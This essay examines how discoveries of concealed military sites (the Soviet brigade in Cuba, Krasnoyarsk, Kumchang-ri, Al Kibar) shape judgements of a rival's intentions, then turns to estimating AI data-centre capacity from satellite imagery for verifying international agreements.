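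An independent photograph can reasonably change beliefs about intentions by removing doubt about the facts. In the earlier example, the chance of hostility is 30%, and 60% of hostile states and 30% of fearful ones build a secret site. A citizen hears the government announce that the rival has one, and believes the government would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 40% if it were false. The announcement should raise the citizen's estimate of hostility only to about 35%.

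A think tank then publishes a photograph that appears to show the site. The citizen believes the think tank would publish such a photograph 90% of the time if the site were real and 10% of the time if it were not, and that its judgment is independent of the government's. The citizen's estimate should rise to about 44%, close to the 46% that would be right if the citizen were certain the site was real. This 9-point rise does not depend on the photograph being vivid. An official who already knew from classified images that the site was real should not change their estimate.

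In Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos apply their findings to a real discovery. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, used commercial images to identify more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter. The two researchers think the command had probably known about the silos long before.

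They suggest that Washington may have kept quiet to protect its intelligence sources, or to avoid domestic pressure for a more confrontational policy. If so, publishing the images could have changed what the government had to do without changing its beliefs about China. They also report speculation that China wanted the silos found, which would make the images a signal that looked like an index. The nuclear weapons expert James Acton described the possible plan as a "shell game", in which the silos would hide the true size of the arsenal and make the missiles harder to target.

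### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies compares the discovery of a concealed site with a costly reassurance while varying how vividly people learn about each. Kim compared threatening and conciliatory troop movements. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos studied discoveries, but they measured support for leaders and policies. An experiment that made the missing comparison could use the two pieces of evidence from the opening situation, a secret building and a verified cut in missiles.

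Each participant would first estimate the chance that a fictional rival is hostile, then say how many out of 100 hostile governments, and out of 100 merely fearful ones, would secretly build a missile plant. The ratio of those two numbers is the participant's own likelihood ratio before the discovery. The participant would also estimate how many governments of each type would offer the missile cut, and say whether having a secret plant would make either type more likely to offer it.

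Everyone would receive the same facts about the plant and the missile cut, including their size, their cost and how inspectors had confirmed them. Some participants would see the facts as figures in a table. Others would also see photographs, with a short account of the discovery or of crews sawing up the missiles. The photographs would have to add no information about what the rival had built or destroyed. A general suspicion of rivals and an overreaction to vividness would then produce different errors.

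| Evidence and its form | Prediction if people are too suspicious | Prediction if vividness sways people too much |
|---|---|---|
| Secret plant, in figures | Too much weight | No excess weight |
| Secret plant, in photographs | Too much weight | Too much weight |
| Missile cut, in figures | Too little weight | No excess weight |
| Missile cut, in photographs | Too little weight | Too much weight |

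The two biases might also operate together, in which case the photographs of the missile cut could partly offset people's suspicion. A researcher could measure this by estimating the weight each participant gave the evidence:

weight = log(odds after ÷ odds before) ÷ log(likelihood ratio)

Suppose participants start at 30% and think a hostile government is twice as likely as a fearful one to build the plant. If they move to 46%, they have given the plant a weight of 1, which is correct by their own standards. If those who see the photographs move to 55%, they have given it a weight of about 1.5.

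Further groups could isolate the effects of secrecy and cost. One would read that the rival had openly declared the plant, and another that inspectors had found a cheap shed with no military use. If people reacted as strongly to the shed as to the plant, the drama of the discovery or the concealment itself would explain the reaction better than the capability the rival had bought. The questionnaire would need separate questions about the rival's intentions, capabilities and resolve, and about the policy the participant would choose.

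People might also judge the plant and the missile cut differently when they see them together. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) shows one way to test this. Its survey of 2,957 American adults described a war with Iran and asked whether they would continue a ground war or launch a nuclear strike. The strike would kill 100,000 or 2 million civilians, depending on the version. Participants later chose again, with the ground war and both strikes side by side. People appalled by the smaller strike could come to support it as a "lesser evil" next to the larger one. In the missing experiment, some participants would judge the plant and the missile cut separately before judging them together, and others would see both from the start.

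A test of the selective attention thesis has to let people ignore evidence. A researcher could give one group a folder of ten reports, including one on the missile cut and another on the plant, and five minutes to read whichever they liked. The researcher would record which reports they opened. If photographs drew people to the report on the plant and away from the one on the missile cut, vividness could change their final judgment even if they correctly weighed everything they read. A second questionnaire a week later would show whether the effect lasted or, as in Reyes's laboratory study, appeared only after a delay.

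The experiment would have to be large. A simple comparison of photographs with figures would need about 165 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31 standard deviations, and about 545 in each group for an effect of 0.17. Testing whether photographs change the weight people give a threat more than the weight they give a reassurance would require about 1,090 people in each of the four groups in the table, or nearly 4,400 in total, if the two effects differed by 0.17.

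Researchers could recruit that many members of the public, but not national leaders. Even if all 120 sitting members of the Knesset took part, split into two equal groups, the experiment would reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. Researchers could get more information from each politician by asking them to judge several fictional rivals, showing photographs of some discoveries and figures for others. But politicians who saw both forms might guess the purpose of the study and try to answer consistently.

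## What governments concluded when a secret site or force was found

Nobody has run that experiment, on national leaders or anyone else. The nearest substitute is to look at what leaders concluded when their own agencies found something a rival had hidden. Declassified records, memoirs and official statements make this possible for four discoveries: a Soviet brigade in Cuba in 1979, a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, a tunnel complex in North Korea in 1998 and a reactor in Syria in 2007.

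### The Soviet brigade in Cuba

In spring 1979 Brzezinski, worried about Soviet and Cuban activity in Central America, ordered a review of all the intelligence on Soviet forces in Cuba. Turner recalled in *The stupidity of "intelligence"* that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, then found an old conclusion in its files that the Soviet troops in Cuba had a unit called a brigade.

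According to the *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter*, analysts first came across vague references to a brigade in 1975. In August 1978 they reported in the president's daily brief that a Soviet ground unit might have been training in Cuba since 1977. In August 1979 American surveillance observed Soviet troops on exercise, and the agencies concluded that the troops belonged to a separate combat unit of about 2,600 men, with three infantry battalions and a tank battalion.

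Turner told Carter that the agencies did not know when the brigade had arrived and had no direct evidence of its mission. If the Soviet Union had left it behind after the 1962 missile crisis, it was most likely a commitment to protect Fidel Castro from an American invasion. If it had come in the mid-1970s, it was probably a symbolic commitment in return for Castro's interventions in Africa. Without the date, the agencies could not tell whether the brigade reflected a defensive purpose or a bargain to support expansion.

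The main costly signal on the other side was SALT II, the treaty limiting strategic nuclear forces that Carter and Brezhnev had signed in June. It was only a partial commitment because the Senate had not yet ratified it.

In *Cuban Crisis Mishandled, Insiders and Outsiders Agree*, Oberdorfer (1979) traced how this ambiguous finding became a crisis. On 17 July an aide told Senator Richard Stone of Florida about reports of Soviet combat troops, and Stone raised the matter at a hearing on the SALT II treaty. At the end of August the trade magazine Aviation Week told government spokesmen that it was about to print the story. The magazine was bluffing, because its editors thought the information too thin to publish, but officials hurriedly telephoned eight senior members of Congress. One of them, Frank Church, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called reporters to his living room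 in Idaho and demanded that the troops leave at once. He later said that the Senate could not ratify the treaty unless they did. The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America* quotes Howard Baker, the Senate's Republican leader, saying that tolerating the troops would let the Soviet Union "thumb their noses at us".

Oberdorfer blamed part of the alarm on the word "combat". Intelligence officials had chosen it to distinguish the brigade from a training unit, but the brigade had no aircraft or ships to carry it and no plausible enemy to fight. He thought "Soviet infantry brigade" would have been more accurate and much less alarming. That name would also have been less vivid, but nobody can say how Congress would have reacted to it.

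Carter's advisers disagreed when the National Security Council met in September. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a National Security Council Meeting* records that Vance, Vice President Walter Mondale and the White House adviser Lloyd Cutler wanted to address only the brigade, through talks and, if those failed, measures in Cuba. Brzezinski and the defence secretary, Harold Brown, thought this too weak and wanted a larger defence budget and a stronger naval presence in the Indian Ocean as well. Carter said voters were demanding action and would give the administration at most a couple of weeks. When Brown and an air force general proposed renewing spy-plane flights over Cuba as a strong gesture, Turner said there was no intelligence need for them.

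The arguments over policy reflected little change in beliefs about Soviet aims. Yarhi-Milo found that the brigade only confirmed Brzezinski's existing view that Moscow was expansionist and did not persuade Carter or Vance. When Brzezinski sent Carter a statement he proposed to make about Cuba, Carter wrote on Brzezinski's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that he should tone down any anti-Soviet rhetoric. This handwritten note to an adviser is better evidence of Carter's attitude than his public statements, which he had to write with the Senate in mind.

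In his televised address *Peace and National Security* on 1 October, Carter (1979) told Americans that the Soviet brigade in Cuba posed no direct threat and was no reason to return to the cold war. He announced more surveillance of the island, a new military headquarters in Florida and regular exercises in the Caribbean, and again asked the Senate to ratify SALT II.

Yarhi-Milo writes that the panic subsided only when American decision makers realised that the brigade had been in Cuba since 1962, but Carter said in his address that the unit had probably existed since the mid-1970s and possibly longer. A later CIA imagery report, *Soviet Brigade Training Cycle, Cuba* (1980), found that Soviet forces had occupied the brigade's main garrison since at least December 1962, which does not prove that they were always the same unit. In *Soviet Combat Troops in Cuba*, Carter (1979) had already told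 reporters on 7 September that such a unit had been on the island for some time, "perhaps for quite a few years". The uproar went on for weeks after that, so ignorance of the brigade's age can't fully explain it.

Turner called the affair the most serious intelligence failure of his time in office and thought it had directly contributed to the collapse of SALT II. The treaty was stalled over the brigade when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the Senate never ratified it. We can't know whether the Senate would have ratified it that autumn without the brigade affair.

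The invasion also affected how officials interpreted the brigade's activity. When the brigade held another exercise in February 1980, Brzezinski asked whether it was normal training or a signal, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. Vance thought it might well be a signal, although a CIA official had just said that such exercises took place about twice a year. There was some reason for suspicion, because Cutler recalled that Washington had told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that it did not want more of them. But Brown saw no fundamental difference from what the brigade had done before. In September, Vance had not thought the brigade's discovery revealed much, and the biggest change since then was the invasion.

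### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower's defences against the other's missiles. It allowed each side to build large early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because radars inland could help guide interceptors. In 1983 an American satellite on a routine sweep photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. By August the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) had described the photographs and complained that Congress had ignored "unambiguous signs" that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war.

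American hawks and doves largely agreed that the radar broke the treaty. In the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Violation*, a board member of the Arms Control Association recalled that four prominent supporters of arms control had called the radar a violation in 1984, before the Reagan administration published its accusation. These four disagreed with the hawks about what the violation meant.

Shultz made the most careful case for worry when he met Shevardnadze in September 1988. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he explained that such radars take a long time to build, so a ban on building them inland gives each side early warning if the other is preparing a nationwide missile defence. A country that already had the radar could abandon the treaty and finish its defences much sooner. This argument depends on what the Soviet Union would be able to do, so it holds even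 if Soviet leaders had no plan to do it.

Moscow claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. But in an internal note of December 1986, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev (1986) conceded that it contradicted the treaty, because its antenna faced inland to cover missiles coming from the north-east. Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Supreme Soviet in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that he called the station an "open violation" and compared its size to that of the Egyptian pyramids.

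The Soviets seem to have committed the violation to save money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon, draws on a book by two former Soviet experts who took part in arms control negotiations. They say that the armed forces needed to close a gap in their early-warning coverage, but that a legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure for construction, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose an easier site inland. Soviet officials had an obvious motive to give this explanation rather than a more sinister one, but Katayev's note supports it, because he described the radar as a warning system in a document he did not write for Americans.

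The hardliners were right that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, but probably wrong about why. The discovery still mattered, because if the Soviet Union would break a treaty to save construction costs, its other treaties constrained it less than they appeared to. Observers therefore had good reason to give somewhat less weight to treaties and more to acts, such as the withdrawal from Afghanistan, that did not depend on Moscow's respect for its legal obligations.

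Reagan and Shultz behaved roughly this way. They came to trust Gorbachev during 1987 and 1988, when he was making costly concessions and the radar was still standing. The radar was also better evidence about Brezhnev, under whom the Soviet Union had planned it, than about Gorbachev, although Gorbachev's government had kept up the cover story. In the 1988 meeting, Shultz accepted that Gorbachev was offering in good faith to turn the station into an international space research centre, but he kept asking whether the radar would still be there.

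The administration took a much harder line on policy. Weeks earlier, it had declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the Soviet Union demolished the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The violation had also strengthened the case for Reagan's missile defence plans, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*. An official could trust Gorbachev more and still refuse to sign another treaty while the Soviet Union was breaking an existing one.

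Photographs of the radar station seem to have had little influence on Shultz. Members of Congress took them during a visit that Soviet officials had allowed, and Shultz told Shevardnadze that they had only confirmed what Washington already knew. Shevardnadze urged him to send more experts to look, but Shultz wanted the radar removed.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. International inspectors monitored the freeze, so it was a costly signal, like a verified missile cut.

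In August 1998 David Sanger reported in the New York Times (*North Korea Site an A-Bomb Plant, U.S. Agencies Say*) that satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into a mountainside north-east of Yongbyon. American intelligence agencies suspected that they were building a new reactor or a plant to extract plutonium. The site was near the village of Kumchang-ri. Two weeks later North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan, so it is hard to say how much of that autumn's alarm came from the tunnels.

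Officials disagreed over how much the digging proved. The State Department said North Korea had not broken the 1994 agreement, because nobody had seen it start building a reactor. In November the American envoy, Charles Kartman, said in Seoul that there was compelling evidence the site was nuclear, but the administration quickly backed off, saying it had strong suspicions but no conclusive proof. Congress threatened to withhold money for the fuel oil.

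President Bill Clinton's government asked to see inside. After months of bargaining and a large American food donation, inspectors visited in May 1999 and found an extensive set of empty tunnels. The State Department announced that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant and was the wrong size and shape for a reactor. It also said that it could not rule out some other nuclear purpose, and that North Korea could adapt the tunnels for a plutonium plant with substantial changes. Inspectors returned a year later and found the tunnels still empty.

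The original suspicion was reasonable even though the tunnels were empty, because North Korea had hidden nuclear work before and this was a large excavation near its main nuclear centre. But North Korea also put many ordinary military installations underground. Digging alone was therefore weak evidence of a bomb programme, and when evidence is that ambiguous, an inspection is more useful than an argument about intentions.

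The inspection's result was also easy to overrate. Suppose an official thought there was a 40% chance that North Korea had a secret nuclear programme, and a 25% chance that any such programme was in these tunnels. Finding them empty should have lowered the official's estimate only to about 33%. By 2002 American agencies had concluded that North Korea did have another secret programme, to enrich uranium, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant.

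### The reactor at Al Kibar

In spring 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs of a building in the desert of eastern Syria. Some, taken inside the building, showed a reactor of the same type as North Korea's at Yongbyon, a type well suited to making plutonium for weapons. Satellites could photograph the building, but its outer walls and roof hid the features that would have identified it as a reactor. The interior photographs were therefore more vivid and much more informative than the satellite images.

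In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), President George W. Bush writes that he strongly suspected he had caught Syria trying to develop nuclear weapons with North Korean help. Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, thought so too and asked him to bomb a suspected reactor building in Syria. Bush asked his intelligence agencies for an assessment. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, reported high confidence that the building held a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because analysts could not find the other facilities Syria would need to turn plutonium into a bomb.

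Bush told Olmert that he could not justify attacking another country unless his intelligence agencies said the reactor was part of a weapons programme. He proposed exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it, with force as a last resort. Vice President Dick Cheney writes in *In My Time* (2011) that he urged an American strike at a meeting of the president's senior advisers. When Bush asked whether anyone agreed with Cheney, nobody raised a hand. Israel destroyed the building in September 2007. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

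This case fits part of the selective attention thesis unusually well. President Bush drew a conclusion about Syria's purpose from striking photographs, while the agencies checked for the facilities that a weapons programme requires and found that most were missing. But Bush then deferred to the agencies on whether to attack, which Reagan never did over Gorbachev. Bush had a particular reason to be careful about going to war on a suspicion, because four years earlier he had invaded Iraq based on intelligence about weapons that did not exist.

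His restraint does not show that the photographs failed to persuade him about Syria's aims, because a leader can believe that a rival wants a bomb and still think an unannounced attack too risky or too hard to defend in public. Syria had also done little to reassure Washington. Its main commitment was its membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the secret reactor undermined that commitment.

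American policy toward North Korea is a more revealing comparison. North Korea shut down Yongbyon under international inspection in July 2007, a few months after Washington saw the photographs, and blew up the plant's cooling tower in June 2008. The Bush administration kept negotiating with North Korea throughout, despite knowing that it had secretly helped Syria build a reactor. One would not expect this from a government that let a vivid discovery crowd out everything else. Cheney thought the policy was a serious mistake, and North Korea's second nuclear test in 2009 suggests that his suspicions had some basis.

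### What the four cases have in common

| Discovery | Was it what officials feared? | Did leaders' views of intent change? | Did American policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade in Cuba | Mostly not; the troops were real but probably not new, and could not attack | Hardly; Brzezinski saw confirmation, Carter and Vance did not | Yes; more exercises and surveillance, and SALT II stalled |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Partly; it broke the treaty but was for early warning | Hawks saw confirmation, while Reagan and Shultz grew more trusting | Yes; it became an obstacle to new arms agreements |
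| Kumchang-ri tunnels | No, the tunnels were empty | Suspicion rose, then eased after the inspection | Yes; Washington put the 1994 agreement in doubt until it had seen inside |
| Al Kibar reactor | Yes, very likely a reactor | Yes, Bush strongly suspected a weapons effort | Little; Bush declined to strike, and Israel did |

The brigade is the best support for the idea that people give too much weight to discoveries. An old and fairly harmless force dominated American politics for a month and helped stall a treaty that would have limited thousands of nuclear weapons. But the overreaction was clearest in Congress and the press. Church faced a difficult re-election campaign in Idaho the following year, so he had reason to sound alarmed whatever he believed. Carter's response was partly meant to satisfy senators whose votes he needed.

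The Krasnoyarsk case counts against the idea that leaders overweight vivid discoveries, at least for Reagan and Shultz. Costly Soviet concessions changed their minds while American satellites could still see the unfinished radar. Al Kibar also counts against it, though less clearly. The photographs were probably the most vivid evidence in any of the four cases, but Bush still wanted to know what his analysts could establish.

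In several of these cases, the people who drew the most hostile conclusions already held hostile views of the adversary. Brzezinski and Cheney did, as did the Heritage Foundation in the case of the radar. Their reactions could reflect general suspicion as easily as the vividness of the discovery.

The inspection of Kumchang-ri is a better test of vividness because, like the president's tour of the tractor factory described earlier, it was both vivid and reassuring. But the American announcement was cautious, and officials insisted on going back a year later. In the autumn after the first inspection, a policy review led by William Perry, a former defence secretary, recommended wider talks with North Korea, but Perry wanted verified limits on its nuclear and missile programmes in return. There is little sign that seeing the empty tunnels made anyone too trusting.

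These judgments are rough, because none of the officials recorded beforehand how likely each type of state was to build such a site.

### Why famous discoveries are a misleading sample

Historians remember the Soviet brigade in Cuba because its discovery caused an uproar. If Stone's source had kept quiet, histories of Soviet forces there might now mention it only briefly. This is a selection problem, because the reaction to a discovery affects whether anyone studies it. The cases that are easiest to find will therefore make strong reactions look normal.

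The bias can be large. Suppose intelligence agencies find 100 hidden sites, 20 of which cause serious alarm, and historians write about all 20 of those but only 8 of the other 80. A reader of the histories will find 28 cases, and 71% of them will have caused alarm, although the true rate is 20%.

The item about the brigade in the president's daily brief in August 1978, a year before the crisis, caused no comparable alarm. This resembles the comparison described at the start, in which a leader reads an estimate in spring and sees photographs in autumn. The comparison is imperfect because in 1979 the agencies were much surer of their facts and the president by then had a treaty before the Senate. But anyone who studied only the crisis would miss the earlier report.

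Other cases are missing because agencies never found the sites, which may belong disproportionately to one type of state, as the earlier arithmetic on unequal detectability showed. Governments also keep many discoveries classified, especially when they decide not to act on them. A researcher can make the opposite mistake by choosing cases like Al Kibar because the leader's restraint is surprising. Four cases picked for being well documented can show that a dramatic discovery does not always change a leader's view of a rival, but not how often it does.

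A better study would choose its cases without regard to how leaders reacted. A researcher could take every suspected hidden facility in, say, ten years of declassified American estimates and check the minutes and letters of the time to see whether leaders' beliefs changed. Most of the cases would probably be unremarkable. The records would still have gaps, because archives may release famous cases sooner, but the researcher would at least know how many discoveries had not changed what leaders believed.

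### Private briefings and public disclosure

Three of the four discoveries became public before the government had decided what to do about them. Carter already knew what Church announced about the brigade, but afterwards he had to satisfy the Senate as well as deal with Moscow.

Publicity also limited what Carter's diplomats could accept. By late July 1979 the State Department had raised the question of a brigade with Soviet officials, according to a note attached to Senator Stone's *Letter From Senator Richard Stone to President Carter*. After the story broke, Vance announced that the status quo was not acceptable. Oberdorfer reports that a friendly senator immediately warned Vance that this implied he could do something about it. When Dobrynin asked whether the troops threatened the United States or broke any agreement, the Americans answered no to both questions. The Soviet Union then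 had little reason to move the troops, and letting them stay, which might have been tolerable in private, looked like a defeat.

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that exposing violations can weaken international rules, contrary to the common view that it strengthens them. States that learn others are cheating may feel less safe, lose faith in the rules, and start to cheat themselves. A government that knows about a violation may therefore conceal it to protect the agreement. On this view, a government that responds quietly to a discovery does not necessarily think it harmless.

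Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) examines a different obstacle, a government's fear that using its proof of a violation will reveal how its satellites or agents obtained it. Carnegie and Carson argue that international organisations can help if they can receive secret intelligence and protect it. At a closed session in February 1993, for instance, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency saw American satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and it then demanded a special inspection. The images persuaded the board without being shown on television. Confidentiality did not prevent a crisis, however, as North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

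Carnegie and Carson study how states enforce rules, so their work does not show whether public disclosure makes leaders think worse of a rival. It does suggest that observers could easily mistake the speeches, deadlines and demands for punishment in public cases for evidence that a leader's beliefs have changed. In private cases, a leader can change their mind without any visible sign.

Al Kibar shows how much control governments can gain by keeping a discovery secret. The American and Israeli governments said almost nothing for months after the bombing, partly because they feared publicity would push Syria to retaliate. Syria, which denied having a reactor, did not retaliate. Washington released the photographs only in April 2008, when they could not create pressure to bomb the building because it no longer existed.

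Public pressure may sometimes help, though. Congress's threats over the fuel oil gave Clinton's negotiators a strong reason to insist on seeing the tunnels at Kumchang-ri, and perhaps gave North Korea a reason to let them. The Soviet Union also eventually admitted the violation at Krasnoyarsk and agreed to dismantle the radar. But Shevardnadze complained to Shultz that Moscow would have preferred confidential talks and had made its own proposals public only because of an "uproar of accusations". In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, an ambassador says the radar had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract a confession that the Soviets were determined not to give. It is hard to tell whether the years of accusations hastened the admission or delayed it.

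The accused government also draws conclusions from a disclosure. According to *Memorandum From Marshall Brement of the National Security Council Staff*, the first Soviet reply about the brigade was less polemical than it might have been and referred to a training centre that had existed for 17 years. Three weeks later the tone in Moscow was harsher. *Minutes of CPSU CC Politburo Meeting* (1979) shows Brezhnev telling his colleagues in private that the Americans had made the story up. One official proposed that a letter to Carter say his administration had taken an active part in a campaign "openly hostile to the Soviet Union", and the Politburo approved the letter subject to the proposed changes. Its members believed that the troops had been in Cuba all along, so they took the sudden uproar as evidence of Washington's intentions.

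## What outsiders can see of AI data centres

Government agencies found the brigade in Cuba, the Krasnoyarsk radar, the North Korean tunnels and the Syrian reactor. Private researchers can now find and measure many AI data centres using satellite images that anyone can buy. The research group Epoch AI tracks 96 such sites, whose computers can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Sites may be missing for reasons other than secrecy, since the researchers prioritise large sites and those that opened in 2024 or later, and they cover the United States more fully than other countries.

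### From cooling equipment to chips

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually sits on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI looks for these cooling units, which appear from above as boxes with fans on top, and for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse can be just as large, but it has lorries and loading bays around its edges.

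The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat each unit can remove. The researchers worked out this relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then estimate the site's IT power, which is the electricity that goes to the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The next step is to estimate the number of chips:

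number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

For many types of server, the second overhead is 1.74. A site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power and chips that draw 1,000 watts each would therefore hold about 57,000 chips. Finally, the researchers convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance.

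Permits and company statements provide a check. For example, data centres usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. The generators can often power the whole site at peak demand, although this is becoming less common at the largest sites.

Images don't show which chips are inside. When the owner hasn't disclosed them, the researchers infer the type from what chips the owner was buying shortly before the building opened. This assumption can affect the estimate of computing capacity more than the power estimate does. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists three operating buildings in Nebraska with the same estimated IT power, 79 MW each. The first has an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third about 111,000, because Google had much better chips available by the time the third opened.

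The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses images mainly to check companies' claims. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

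The same study estimates power from substations at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The local utility had said that one substation would supply 150 MW. Another looked about the same size, so the study estimated that it would supply about the same amount, and the utility's later announcements matched this estimate. The study relies on Epoch AI for calculations based on cooling equipment. The study's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two organisations' methods are not independent.

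### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, owns a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in the country. For Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye judged them unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded them from the estimate. That left four buildings that appeared complete.

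The table combines their figures with those in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which gives the history of each building.

| Step | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IT power that the cooling could support in four buildings | 286 MW | Cooling equipment in satellite images |
| The same, allowing for empty racks | 216 MW | Reported occupancy of about 76% in the surrounding district |
| IT power of the three buildings already running | 170 MW | Signs of activity in satellite images |
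| Chips in those three buildings | 113,000 | Estimates of Huawei's chip sales |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Huawei's disclosures about its chips' performance |

The signs of activity were small. In some images the cooling-tower fans have coloured ghosts, which means they were turning, and one image seems to show water vapour above a tower. Cars had also appeared outside one of the buildings.

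About 105,000 of the chips are Ascend 910Cs, each with about 0.76 times the performance of an H100. Together they equal roughly 80,000 H100s, and 8,000 older chips add a little more. Nvidia's recent B200 and B300 chips each perform about as well as 2.5 H100s, so a site with the same number of them would have far more computing capacity.

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity if their figure for Colossus 2 is right. The exact share is quite uncertain, but Horinger is far smaller even at the top of this range.

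### How far off the estimates can be

Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, but Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence. But the researchers had used some of that evidence to tune the model, so its errors at a new site could be larger.

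Combining several sources can narrow the range of estimates. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates put the total power per building between 139 and 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. In one of their larger mistakes, they took the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and their model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

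Data centres below 100 MW are a more serious blind spot, because they attract less news coverage but together could hold a large share of the world's AI chips. Some larger buildings are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists finds that images are much better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one.

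These gaps are probably wider in China, where fewer documents are available. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of the country's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own estimate, based on tracking more than 1,000 buildings, is over 24 gigawatts for ordinary and AI data centres combined, though they work for a firm that sells such data.

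### Size without purpose

Outsiders can estimate roughly how much computing a building could support from a photograph of its cooling towers, but they can't tell who is using the computers or what for. Even at well-documented American sites, researchers often don't know the user. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from cloud companies, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret.

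The evidence that the Horinger campus is for AI comes partly from documents. Its dense cooling suggests powerful chips, but Cottier and Bye also relied on Huawei's descriptions of the servers, which the company designed mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many different customers.

Large AI sites can also be hard to tell from other heavy users in electricity records, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power day and night too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, some of which use as much as 500 MW.

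A military data centre would need the same kinds of chips, cooling and power supply as a commercial one, so the two would probably look alike from above. Both could have fences and checkpoints, since companies also guard buildings that contain billions of dollars' worth of chips. The Krasnoyarsk radar was easier to interpret because its location and the direction it faced showed what it could track.

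A data centre's use can also change without construction. A company could finish training a chatbot on Friday and lease the same chips to a defence ministry on Monday, and the building would look the same from above. Thermal images may soon make it easier to tell whether a site is running, but they don't show what the chips are computing. The Federation of American Scientists points to a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can take thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres.

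Documents and people can reveal more about a data centre's purpose than photographs can. A contract can name the customer, an inspector can check records of what the chips have run, and an employee can describe the work. A government that has only photographs must infer the purpose from its beliefs about the owner.

### How likely a hidden site is to be found

Researchers who study how to verify international agreements on AI have asked how large a secret site could be before outsiders noticed it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller data centres are much harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

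The threshold comes from a single test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have other sources and can take more images. But the sample consisted of known data centres, and a government that wanted to hide a site would presumably make it harder to recognise.

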